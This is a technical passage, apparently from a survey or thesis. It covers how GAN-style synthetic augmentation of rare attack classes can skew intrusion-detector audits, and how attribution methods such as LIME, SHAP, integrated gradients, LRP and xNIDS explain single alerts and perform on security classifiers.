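Augmentation usually adds synthetic records only to the rare classes, so the proportion of real records differs between classes. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance*, call this "fidelity asymmetry". When they balanced a dataset of 400 migraine patients, the largest class remained entirely real, but the smaller classes were 7–15% real. The smallest class, with 17 real records, had about 13.5 synthetic records for each real one.

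Adding synthetic records to the 52 U2R records in NSL-KDD to match the 995 R2L records would leave U2R about 5% real. An audit that reports one synthetic share for the whole dataset would hide that evidence about how the detector recognises U2R rests almost entirely on the generator, while evidence about benign traffic rests on captured flows. The auditor needs the share and number of real records in each class.

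The proposed remedy is to multiply every class by the same factor. If synthetic records double each class, every class is half real and half synthetic, so a fault that the generator introduces everywhere is no longer more common in the rare attack classes. But the class imbalance remains, because the 52 U2R records become 104 while every other class also doubles.

The evidence that equal shares improve accuracy is thin. These are the macro F1 scores after the researchers had merged two closely related migraine types:

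| Classifier | No synthetic records | Full balance | Every class × 2 | Every class × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer (neural network for tables) | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 0.686 | 0.871 | 0.775 | 0.831 |
| Average of eight classifiers | 0.801 | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.841 |

Doubling scored 0.004 higher than full balance on average, but TabNet did much better with full balance. Scores for a single classifier typically varied by 0.04 or more between test folds. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo ran no significance tests, offered no formal theory of the effect, and did not examine whether unequal shares of real records change explanations. Augmented training sets do contain such unequal shares, but it remains a hypothesis that they cause harm.

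### Changes in which features matter

Synthetic records can also change which features appear to matter most, a problem known as importance drift. *K-IPO* (Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 20 two-class datasets on subjects such as customer churn, machine faults and telescope signals, but none on intrusion detection.

They ranked the features before and after augmentation and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

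τ = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. Four features form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses one pair and leaves five in the same order, which gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

Their remedy, K-IPO, works with any generator. It first ranks the features of the original data by the ANOVA F-score, which is high when a feature's class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. It then generates a block of candidate records, adds them provisionally and ranks the features again. If τ stays above a chosen threshold, the block goes into the training set. Otherwise, K-IPO splits the block into smaller chunks, tests each one and generates a new block if too few pass. A user can also require the top few features to keep their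 exact order.

CTGAN without this filter sometimes predicted better than K-IPO while changing the ranking far more. Four of the datasets where this happened are:

| Dataset | F1: CTGAN | F1: SMOTE | F1: K-IPO | τ: CTGAN | τ: SMOTE | τ: K-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | 0.953 | 0.928 | 0.941 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Customer churn | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
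| Gamma-ray telescope | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.929 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Online shoppers | 0.936 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The robot data have 20 features, which form 190 pairs. A τ of 0.02 means that about 97 pairs kept their order and 93 reversed it, so the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. An auditor who saw only the F1 score would not see this. The drift also varied between runs. On a dataset of bank customers, τ for CTGAN averaged 0.12 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, so two generators trained on the same data could lead to very different rankings.

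K-IPO had the best or joint best τ on all 20 datasets, but this is largely because it rejects the records that lower τ. A more independent test compared the trained classifiers' top features with those chosen by seven statistical methods, and K-IPO came first on 15 datasets. The filter can also be too strict for its generator. At a threshold of 0.7, it could not collect enough CTGAN records on three datasets, though it collected enough SMOTE records on all 20.

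It is not clear how much of the drift comes from errors in the synthetic records. Changing the class balance can reorder F-scores even if the new records are perfect. Duplicating the rare records would have isolated that effect, but Tyrovolas and colleagues did not include that comparison. SMOTE also balanced the classes but usually changed the ranking much less than CTGAN did, which suggests that the generator causes a good part of the drift.

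An auditor should also be wary of treating the original ranking as correct. If a testbed artefact ranks first in the captured records, K-IPO will keep it there. The F-score is computed for one feature at a time, so it could fail to reveal the packet-length mismatch in the example above.

### Readable limits on generated records

Another approach is to set rules for valid records and reject any record that breaks them. *Close to Reality* (Camilo da Silva, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, DPG-da. It trains a random forest on the original data and combines the tests in the trees, such as "credit score at least 600", into a range of allowed values for each feature in each class. A search then alters a real minority record over many rounds, favouring versions that stay within the ranges, differ clearly from the original and change few features.

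In an invented loan example, the search lowers an applicant's credit score from 620 to 610, 605 and then 590, where it rejects the record because the score is below the limit of 600. An auditor can read that limit and see which features changed along the way, but can do neither with a GAN.

On 27 benchmark datasets, none of them about intrusion detection, DPG-da had the best average rank for macro F1 among the eight methods that rarely or never produced records that broke the rules (2.5, against 5.3 for CTGAN and 4.0 for simple duplication). On a mammography dataset, however, DPG-da reduced macro F1 from 0.790 without augmentation to 0.554. It took an average of 1,809 seconds to generate records, compared with 1.4 for CTGAN.

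In the validity tests, the highest violation rate was about 50%, for a variant of SMOTE, which is not a GAN, on a breast cancer dataset. CTGAN, which is a GAN, had negligible violations. But the rules limit each feature separately, so they cannot require mean packet length to equal bytes divided by packets, and all 588 faulty records in the example could pass.

Readable rules can also be wrong. In the breast cancer data, the extracted range for mitoses, a score for cell division, starts at 1.5 for one class and 4.0 for the other. Camilo da Silva and colleagues illustrate the method with a real record whose score is 1, which lies outside both ranges. For an invented education dataset, the ranges for the two classes are identical, so they do not help distinguish them. An operator using this approach on flow records would do better to add rules based on how computer networks work.

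K-IPO and the paper by Camilo da Silva and colleagues share several datasets, and comparing their results casts doubt on K-IPO's predictive scores. On abalone, a set of shellfish measurements, classifiers trained with CTGAN records have an F1 of 0.925 in K-IPO and a macro F1 of 0.599 in the other paper. The classifiers and thresholds differ, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Synthetic records in the test data could explain it, although Tyrovolas and colleagues say they tested on untouched original records. The drift results are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare feature rankings, not predictions.

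### When synthetic records might help

A rare class can contain shortcuts even before augmentation. Suppose 18 of the 20 real attacks in the example came from one tool that always waits exactly one second between guesses. Duplicating the records or weighting the class leaves this pattern in 90% of the attacks. If a generator varies the delay so that only half of its 980 records show the pattern, the share falls to (18 + 490) ÷ 1,000, or 51%, and the detector is more likely to learn other patterns.

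Training a GAN on those 20 records does not encourage this, because the objective rewards matching the data, including the one-second gap. The image generator that Qraitem and colleagues used could place any animal against any background because it had learned from a huge collection of other pictures. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports that adding text written by language models helped most where real data were scarcest, with F1 rising from 0.006 to 0.836 for one patent category. The language models' earlier training on other text may explain this result. A flow generator would need a comparable outside source, such as recordings of the same attack on other networks or timing limits set by an expert.

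The effect of synthetic data can depend on the share of real data in the training set. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), adding 40,000 synthetic images to only 500 real ones (about 1% of the total) made a classifier worse. With about 20,000 real images (a third of the total), the same synthetic set helped the classifier outperform one trained on all 58,499 real images. Rare attack classes are usually closer to the first case, with a small share of real records. In intrusion detection, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that mixing real and synthetic records without controlling the class proportions lowered macro F1 on CICIDS2017 from 0.97 to 0.87.

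*Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) derives an error term from the generator's bias that does not shrink as the number of real records grows. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) estimates the effect of this bias using the majority class. For a detector, that would mean generating synthetic benign flows, measuring how the error on them differs from the error on real benign flows, and applying the same correction to the attack class. The method assumes that the generator has similar bias on both classes, which is doubtful if it learned one from a million flows and the other from 20.

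The strongest practical argument for generators is that an auditor can produce as many records as an audit needs. A generator can quickly produce another 100,000 synthetic examples of a rare attack, while real examples can't be captured on request. The auditor can count how often a suspicious pattern occurs, check that each record's flow features are arithmetically consistent, and remove faulty records before retraining. For the mismatch in the example, 100,000 new records would put its frequency at 60%, to within about 0.3 percentage points. The operator has to keep the generator, its settings and the exact records used in training, or the auditor will be inspecting a different source from the one used to train the detector.

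## How attribution methods explain a single alert

An attribution method takes a trained detector and one flow record, and calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the detector's score. For the password-guessing flow that scored 0.97, it might return +0.41 for the mean gap between packets, +0.30 for the number of packets from the server, and small values for the other features. An analyst deciding whether to escalate the alert would then know which fields to look at first.

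*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) divides attribution methods into black-box methods, which use only the records submitted to the network and the scores it returns, and white-box methods, which use the network's weights. To measure a feature's effect, both kinds must compare the record with one in which the feature is missing, but a neural network requires a number in every input. Each method therefore substitutes another value for the feature, and the attribution depends on that value.

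### Fitting a simple model around the record

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the detector near one record with a straight-line formula.

1. Make many altered copies of the record, each with a random subset of its features removed.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original record.
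4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using at most K features. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

where x is the original record, f(z) is the detector's score for the altered copy z, and z′ lists which features the copy kept. D is a distance, σ sets how fast the weight falls, and Ω penalises complexity, in this case by ruling out more than K features.

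Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post gave high weight to "Posting", a word from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. LIME revealed a shortcut that could not be seen from the accuracy figure, but the word was present in the post being explained.

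A word can be removed from a text, but a field such as duration can't be removed from a flow record, because every flow has one. As Warnecke and colleagues describe it, LIME sets the chosen entries to zero. The straight line that LIME fits can also be a poor match if the score bends sharply near the record. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the fit's error on the altered copies can be measured, so an audit can report it with the attributions.

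Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, judged a single straight line too crude for security classifiers. LEMNA alters the record in the same way but fits a mixture of K linear models:

y = Σ πₖ × (βₖ · x + εₖ), for k from 1 to K

Here βₖ holds the coefficients of one linear model, πₖ is its weight and εₖ is random error. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning each altered copy to one of the models and refitting each model to the copies assigned to it. LEMNA then takes the linear model that best matches the detector near the original record and ranks the features by its coefficients. Guo and colleagues used 500 altered copies and six linear models, and one explanation took about ten seconds.

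LEMNA also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ, a constraint called fused lasso. This suits program code, where adjacent bytes are related. Guo and colleagues set the limit to 0.0001 for code, but to 10,000 for a PDF malware detector whose features were more independent, which in effect removed the constraint. Flow features fit neither case well. Many depend on each other, but they appear in the record in whatever order the exporter writes the columns. With a tight limit, a feature could receive a high coefficient only because it is next to an important one.

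### Dividing the score among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a detector, the features take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the payoff. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in a set S keep the record's values and the others vary as they do in the background data. With M features, the attribution of feature i is

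φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average score when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result is the average change over every order in which one could fill in the record. With two features A and B there are only two orders:

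φ_A = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this formula under the name SHAP. They prove that, once v is fixed, it is the only way of adding up feature effects that has three properties. The attributions and the average background score add up to the record's score. A missing feature gets zero. If the detector changes so that a feature contributes more, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The proof takes v as given, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of v as often the most consequential modelling choice.

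A record with 80 features has 2⁸⁰ sets of features, or about 10²⁴, which is too many to compute the sum in full. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of sets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but derives its weights from the Shapley formula. With four features, each set of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and each set of two has a weight of 0.125. Deep SHAP is a faster white-box version that combines approximate values for small parts of the network, layer by layer.

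### Working through the network itself

The gradient of a network is the slope of its score with respect to each feature. It makes a poor attribution because scores level off. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. When the feature is 2, the slope is zero, even though the feature accounts for the whole score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the record x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i

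IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the record. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice the method replaces the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. It needs a smooth enough model, so it works for neural networks but not for the decision trees that did well in Zaro's experiments.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each have a uniqueness proof, but they can give different attributions for the same record. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a score equal to the smaller of two features, with a baseline of 0 for both and a record with the values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the entire score of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the record. Shapley values assign ½ to each feature, because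 the score rises only when the second feature to be changed from its baseline takes its actual value, and either feature can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two results is somewhat subjective.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), works backwards from the score. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and received 2 from the packet count and 1 from the duration, it passes 0.4 back to the packet count and 0.2 to the duration.

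The proportions become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. If one input contributes 2.0 and another contributes −1.9, the total is only 0.1, so the same unit would pass back +12 and −11.4. A common version of the rule, given in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), adds a small constant to the total. A constant of 0.5 reduces the two values to +2 and −1.9, but these add up to 0.1 instead of 0.6, so the rest of the relevance is lost.

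LRP is quick. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) found in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that it took about three times as long as computing the score on one image network. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the network computes the score. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks with identical scores for every input can receive different LRP attributions, which could not happen with integrated gradients.

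| Method | What it needs | What it computes | Comparison value for a missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores | One linear fit to altered copies | Usually zero |
| LEMNA | Scores | Several linear fits to altered copies | Usually zero |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores | A weighted linear fit over sets of features | Values from background records |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Slopes added up along a line | One baseline record |
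| LRP | Weights and unit outputs | One backward pass | Zero, implicitly |

### One missed attack, three sets of background data

The comparison value decides whether an auditor can see an artefact that came from the generator. Return to the training set with 20 real attacks and 980 synthetic ones, and add 1,000 benign flows. Let A be 1 if the mean packet length disagrees with bytes divided by packets, which is true of 588 synthetic attacks and nothing else. Let B be 1 if the flow shows a true sign of attack, which every attack does and no benign flow does. An invented detector scores

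0.7A + 0.3B

and raises an alert at 0.5 or above. A well-trained network would learn to rely on B, but these weights keep the arithmetic short. A real attack has A = 0 and B = 1, so it scores 0.3 and the detector misses it.

For a weighted sum like this one, if the features vary independently, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the record's value and the background average. The auditor who asks why the detector missed the attack gets a different answer for each background:

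| Background data | Mean of A | Mean of B | Average score | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign flows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.300 |
| Balanced training set | 0.294 | 0.5 | 0.356 | −0.206 | +0.150 |
| Synthetic attacks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.720 | −0.420 | 0 |

In every row, the average score and the two attributions add up to 0.3, so all three explanations are arithmetically correct. With benign flows as background, the artefact does not appear in the explanation, because neither the real attack nor benign traffic has the mismatch and A cannot account for any difference between them. The explanation lists only the true sign of attack, so the detector looks sound. With the balanced training set as background, A has a larger effect than B, and it lowers the score because the packet lengths are consistent. That is not a sensible reason to trust a flow, so the auditor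 should examine the training data. With the synthetic attacks as background, the mismatch accounts for the whole difference between the alert's score and the average.

Benign flows suit an analyst who wants to know what sets an alert apart from ordinary traffic. They are also the natural choice for developers who follow Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero. But an auditor investigating a missed attack needs to know why it scored lower than the attacks the detector catches, and a benign background cannot show this.

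Methods that set missing features to zero can miss the artefact in the same way. LIME and LEMNA would replace A = 0 with 0, which changes nothing. LRP would assign A no relevance, because an input of zero contributes nothing to the next layer. However, the result depends on how the features are scaled. If they are scaled from 0 for the lowest training value to 1 for the highest, zero stands for the lowest value and the artefact stays hidden. If they are standardised to a mean of zero, zero stands for the training average and the attribution of A becomes −0.206. Scaling is not usually regarded as part of the explanation, but it can determine whether an auditor finds the artefact.

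Describing the background as "the training set" is also too vague, because the attribution depends on the mix of benign and attack records. If the auditor draws background records from 100,000 benign flows and the same 1,000 attacks, the average of A is 0.006 and its attribution shrinks to −0.004. A rare artefact can receive a small attribution even when the background is balanced. If only 5% of the synthetic attacks had the mismatch, the attribution would be −0.017, although the detector would still add 0.7 to the score of any flow that had it.

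The auditor must report which records they used as background data, how many they used, how they selected them, what share of each class was synthetic, and how the pipeline scaled the features. If the detector was trained with GAN-generated data, the auditor should explain the same real attack twice, once with benign flows as the background and once with synthetic attacks, and compare the results.

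### Why related flow features cause trouble

The example treats the mismatch as a single column that can change on its own, but real flow features are arithmetically related. The password-guessing flow lasted 2 seconds and carried 4,600 bytes, or 2,300 bytes per second. If a method replaces the duration with 60 seconds from a background record, the altered record describes a flow that cannot exist, because it still lists 2,300 bytes per second although 4,600 bytes in 60 seconds is only about 77.

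Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixed records distort Shapley attributions because they may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients has the same problem because the midpoint between two valid flows breaks the same arithmetic as a SMOTE record. A GAN-augmented detector could also give an altered copy of a benign flow a high score because the copy resembles a faulty synthetic attack.

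A mismatch between columns is also hard to recognise when each column gets its own attribution. For example, suppose a detector adds 0.7 to its score whenever the mean packet length differs from bytes divided by packets. It misses a real attack with 10 packets, 1,000 bytes and a mean length of 100. The background is a single synthetic attack with 20 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean length of 200, which should be 250. The mismatch disappears only when all three values come from the real attack, so each feature gets a Shapley value of −0.233. An analyst can't tell from these three equal values that the detector is checking the mean length against the other two columns.

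If the background is instead a valid benign flow with 30 packets, 9,000 bytes and a mean length of 300, all three attributions are zero. Both complete records are consistent, so the detector adds nothing to their scores for a mismatch. But all six mixtures of the two records are inconsistent, and the detector adds 0.7 to each of their scores. An auditor who keeps the scores of the altered records as well as the final attributions would notice this.

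Replacing the three related features as a group avoids splitting the effect, and gives the group an attribution of −0.7 in the comparison with the synthetic attack. Alternatively, an analyst can change only the packets and bytes and recalculate the mean length. This keeps every altered record valid, but it cannot show how the detector responds to an invalid record, so it would miss the artefact.

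Attribution methods can also divide credit arbitrarily among equivalent features. CICFlowMeter writes some features twice, and training may place all the weight on the first copy, all on the second, or half on each. The resulting detectors would give every real flow the same score, but integrated gradients would rank the two copies differently in each detector. An auditor who compared the rankings might conclude that the detectors work differently, when they differ only in how the weight is split between the copies.

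### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

There are two main ways to fill in missing features. Interventional Shapley values take them from background records regardless of the fixed features. Conditional Shapley values take them only from records that match the fixed features, or from a model of such records. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, but their practical approximations assume independent features and so behave like the interventional version.

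*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that uses only one of two correlated binary features. Suppose each feature is 1 in half of the records, the two agree in 90% of records, and both are 1 in the record being explained.

| Version | Feature the model reads | Feature the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | +0.3 | +0.2 |

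The conditional version gives the ignored feature credit because knowing it makes the other feature easier to predict. This misleads an auditor who wants to know which inputs the detector uses. But the conditional version also gives two identical columns equal credit, however training divided the weight between them, and it does not score impossible records if the model of the data is accurate.

Specialists disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one evaluates a model at points where no data exist and can give implausibly large attributions to correlated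 features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives research into gene expression in blood cancer as an example of when to use conditional values, because the aim there is to learn about the disease rather than the model.

Auditing a detector is closer to debugging, which favours the interventional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also points out a practical obstacle to the conditional version, which requires a further model of how the features relate. For a class with 20 real attacks, that model would have little data to learn from, and using the GAN to supply the model would bring the generator's errors into the explanation.

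The conditional version can still help expose an artefact. For the missed attack in the example with A and B, conditional values computed on the balanced training set are −0.340 for A and +0.284 for B, compared with −0.206 and +0.150 for the interventional version. A has a larger effect because most training attacks have the mismatch, so a flow with the true sign of attack but no mismatch is unusual in that dataset. Such flows are normal on a real network, where no attack has the mismatch.

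### Attributions describe the detector

An attribution of +0.41 for the gap between packets means that the detector's score depends on that gap, given the chosen method and background data. It does not show that short gaps cause intrusions, that slowing the connection would stop the attacker, or that an attack took place, because attributions also explain the scores of false alarms.

An "interventional" attribution method changes a number in a record and runs the detector again. The name can mislead analysts into thinking that the method shows what caused the traffic. On a real network, an attacker who waited longer between packets would also change the duration, the bytes per second and possibly the server's replies. To find out what caused the traffic, an analyst has to look at evidence outside the detector, such as the packets themselves or the server's login records.

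A surprising attribution may also come from a fault in the model, a fault in the attribution method or artefacts of altering the data, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate these causes. If an explanation gives high weight to a feature with no plausible link to the attack, the auditor should build records in which that feature changes and all other values remain possible, then check whether the score changes as the attribution implies.

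## How well explanations perform on security classifiers

Researchers have tested attribution methods on malware detectors, programs that search code for vulnerabilities and, more recently, intrusion detectors. Five of the six studies below report no GAN-generated training data, and the abstract of the sixth, which introduces the EXP-SEC framework, does not mention any. Applying their results to GAN-augmented detectors is therefore an inference.

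### Six criteria and how to compute them

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explanations in security, and later studies reuse several of them.

Descriptive accuracy is the usual measure of fidelity. The tester removes the k features that the explanation ranks highest, normally by setting them to zero, and runs the detector again:

DA_k = score for the original class after removing the top k features

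If the explanation picked out the features that the detector relies on, the score falls quickly. Suppose two methods explain the password-guessing alert that scored 0.97, with these invented results:

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Method B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The area is the average height of the curve. A low "accuracy" is good here, so Method A is better because its area is smaller.

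Sparsity matters because an analyst can check only a few features. The tester scales the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and counts what share of them falls within a distance r of zero, for every r from 0 to 1. The area under that curve equals one minus the average size of the scaled attributions. If one of ten features has an attribution of 1, another has 0.5 and the other eight have 0, the average size is 0.15 and the area is 0.85. A larger area means a sparser explanation, but the features in a sparse explanation can still be the wrong ones.

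A method is complete if it returns a usable explanation for every possible input. For one harmless Android app, SHAP returned nothing but zeros.

Stability is the overlap between the top k features in repeated runs on the same record. If two runs share three of their top ten features, the stability is 0.3. A score of 1.0 means that the method picks the same top k features every time, but retraining the detector or the GAN that supplied its data could still change the ranking.

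Efficiency is the time per explanation. Robustness is whether an explanation keeps reflecting the decision when an attacker tries to separate the two.

### Malware and vulnerable code

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware from app permissions and similar properties, Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, DAMD reads the instructions of Android apps, and VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They explained the decisions of all four with LIME, LEMNA, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. These are the averages over the four systems:

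| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.013 |

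The LRP time is the mean of the four measured times. The summary in the original paper gives 0.05 seconds, which is their sum.

Integrated gradients and LRP performed best overall. Both use the network's own weights, so they don't have to estimate its behaviour from randomly altered copies of the input, and they give the same answer every time. Plain gradients share these advantages and did almost as well on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, but much worse on the two systems that read sequences. On DAMD, for example, their descriptive accuracy (lower is better) was 0.858, against 0.499 for integrated gradients. LIME doesn't use the weights, but it matched integrated gradients on the source code (0.571 against 0.574).

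The three methods that rely on random copies were also incomplete. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least about 5% of the copies must receive the opposite label for the fitted model to be meaningful. Only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ met this condition. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, so removing them from a malicious app changes its label, but removing features from a benign app rarely does. This problem affects explanations of missed attacks more than explanations of alerts, because the detector labels missed attacks as benign.

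The explanations exposed artefacts in all four systems, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal problems that don't show up in test scores. Mimicus+ relied partly on the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet permission as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have them too. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets.

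For cases where an auditor can't access the weights, Warnecke and colleagues tried training a new network to imitate the original's outputs and then applying LRP to the copy. They consider this better than using a black-box method, but the copy's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% on Drebin+ and only about 55% on Mimicus+.

### Intrusion detectors that remember earlier traffic

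Many intrusion detectors score a packet partly by what came before it. An attacker who scans a machine to identify its operating system may try several protocols, but each packet uses only one of them. An explanation of the last packet alone would leave out most of the scan. Wei, Li and colleagues, in *XNIDS*, designed a method for such detectors. It has four steps:

1. Find a short history that reproduces the alert. The method reruns the detector on the most recent inputs, doubling their number if the score differs from the original by 0.01 or more and halving it otherwise. It then drops hosts and protocols that make no difference.
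2. Make altered copies of the remaining inputs, favouring the latest ones.
3. Divide the features into groups, such as TCP fields and UDP fields, following the detector's own grouping where it is known.
4. Fit a linear model to the detector's scores that uses few groups and few features.

The fit minimises

(1 ÷ 2n) × Σ(y − g)² + (1 − α)λ × Σ √p_q × ‖β_q‖ + αλ × Σ|β|

where y is the detector's score for each of the n copies, g is the linear model's score, β_q holds the coefficients of group q, and p_q is the number of features in that group. The middle term removes whole groups and the last one removes single features. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on removing groups. If an alert has nothing to do with UDP, all the UDP fields tend to disappear together. LEMNA's limit on differences between neighbouring columns makes little sense here, because a packet cannot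 use both protocols.

They tested xNIDS on four detectors. Kitsune ran on its own dataset, and ODDS, a detector of automated traffic, ran on a 2017 denial-of-service dataset. RNN-IDS and AE-IDS both ran on NSL-KDD. Averaging their results over the four gives:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNIDS | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
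| LRP | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| LEMNA | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

xNIDS had the best descriptive accuracy and sparsity on every detector. Integrated gradients had the best average descriptive accuracy on malware and code but came fifth of six here. An operator therefore cannot choose a method for an intrusion detector from the malware results alone. LRP did well in both studies.

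Part of xNIDS's lead comes from its use of earlier inputs. The other methods explained only the current input, and Wei and colleagues estimate that for 26–36% of the anomalous samples this input did not contain enough information for a proper explanation. This argument is weaker for the two detectors tested on NSL-KDD, because that dataset is only a sample of the original records and the row before an attack may not be the traffic that preceded it.

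### From an explanation to a blocking rule

Wei and colleagues also turn explanations into firewall rules. If the important features point to one kind of traffic from one machine, xNIDS blocks that flow. If the machine attacks over several protocols, it blocks the machine, and if many machines are involved, it blocks the matching traffic from all of them. The operator can list services that xNIDS must never block and choose how aggressive the rules are.

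Rules that blocked only malicious flows stopped 74.3% of attack traffic and 0.3% of benign traffic. Rules that followed the scope suggested by the explanation stopped 95.7% of attack traffic and 1.5% of benign traffic. Blocking whole machines stopped 97.3% of attack traffic but also a good deal of benign traffic.

Infected machines also send ordinary traffic, and the detectors flagged 137,583 such benign samples. The original rules blocked 136,425 of them, while a narrower rule that dropped only connection requests from the infected machines blocked none. The explanation therefore reduced the damage from these false alarms but did not stop the detectors from raising them.

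After Wei and colleagues retrained the detector on "augmented data", the number of samples it blocked from a previously unseen kind of benign traffic fell from 35,562 to 1,141. They do not describe these data as GAN-generated, and they mention GANs only as a possible way to make detectors more robust in future.

*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) extends the idea of feature groups with EXP-SEC, which allows a feature to belong to several groups and gives some groups more importance than others. Bytes per second, for example, could belong with both the size features and the timing features. EXP-SEC also isolates the packets that probably caused an alert and translates the result into terms that analysts use.

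Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC beats xNIDS on measures that score groups and account for overlaps, but performs about the same on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability. So the method improved most on measures that reflect its own design. Its explanations may well be easier to use, but these results don't show that it identifies the features behind a decision more accurately than xNIDS does.

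### Different methods give different reasons

Warnecke and colleagues found that the top ten features differed considerably from one explanation method to another, and for VulDeePecker every method produced a different set, so the choice of method matters.

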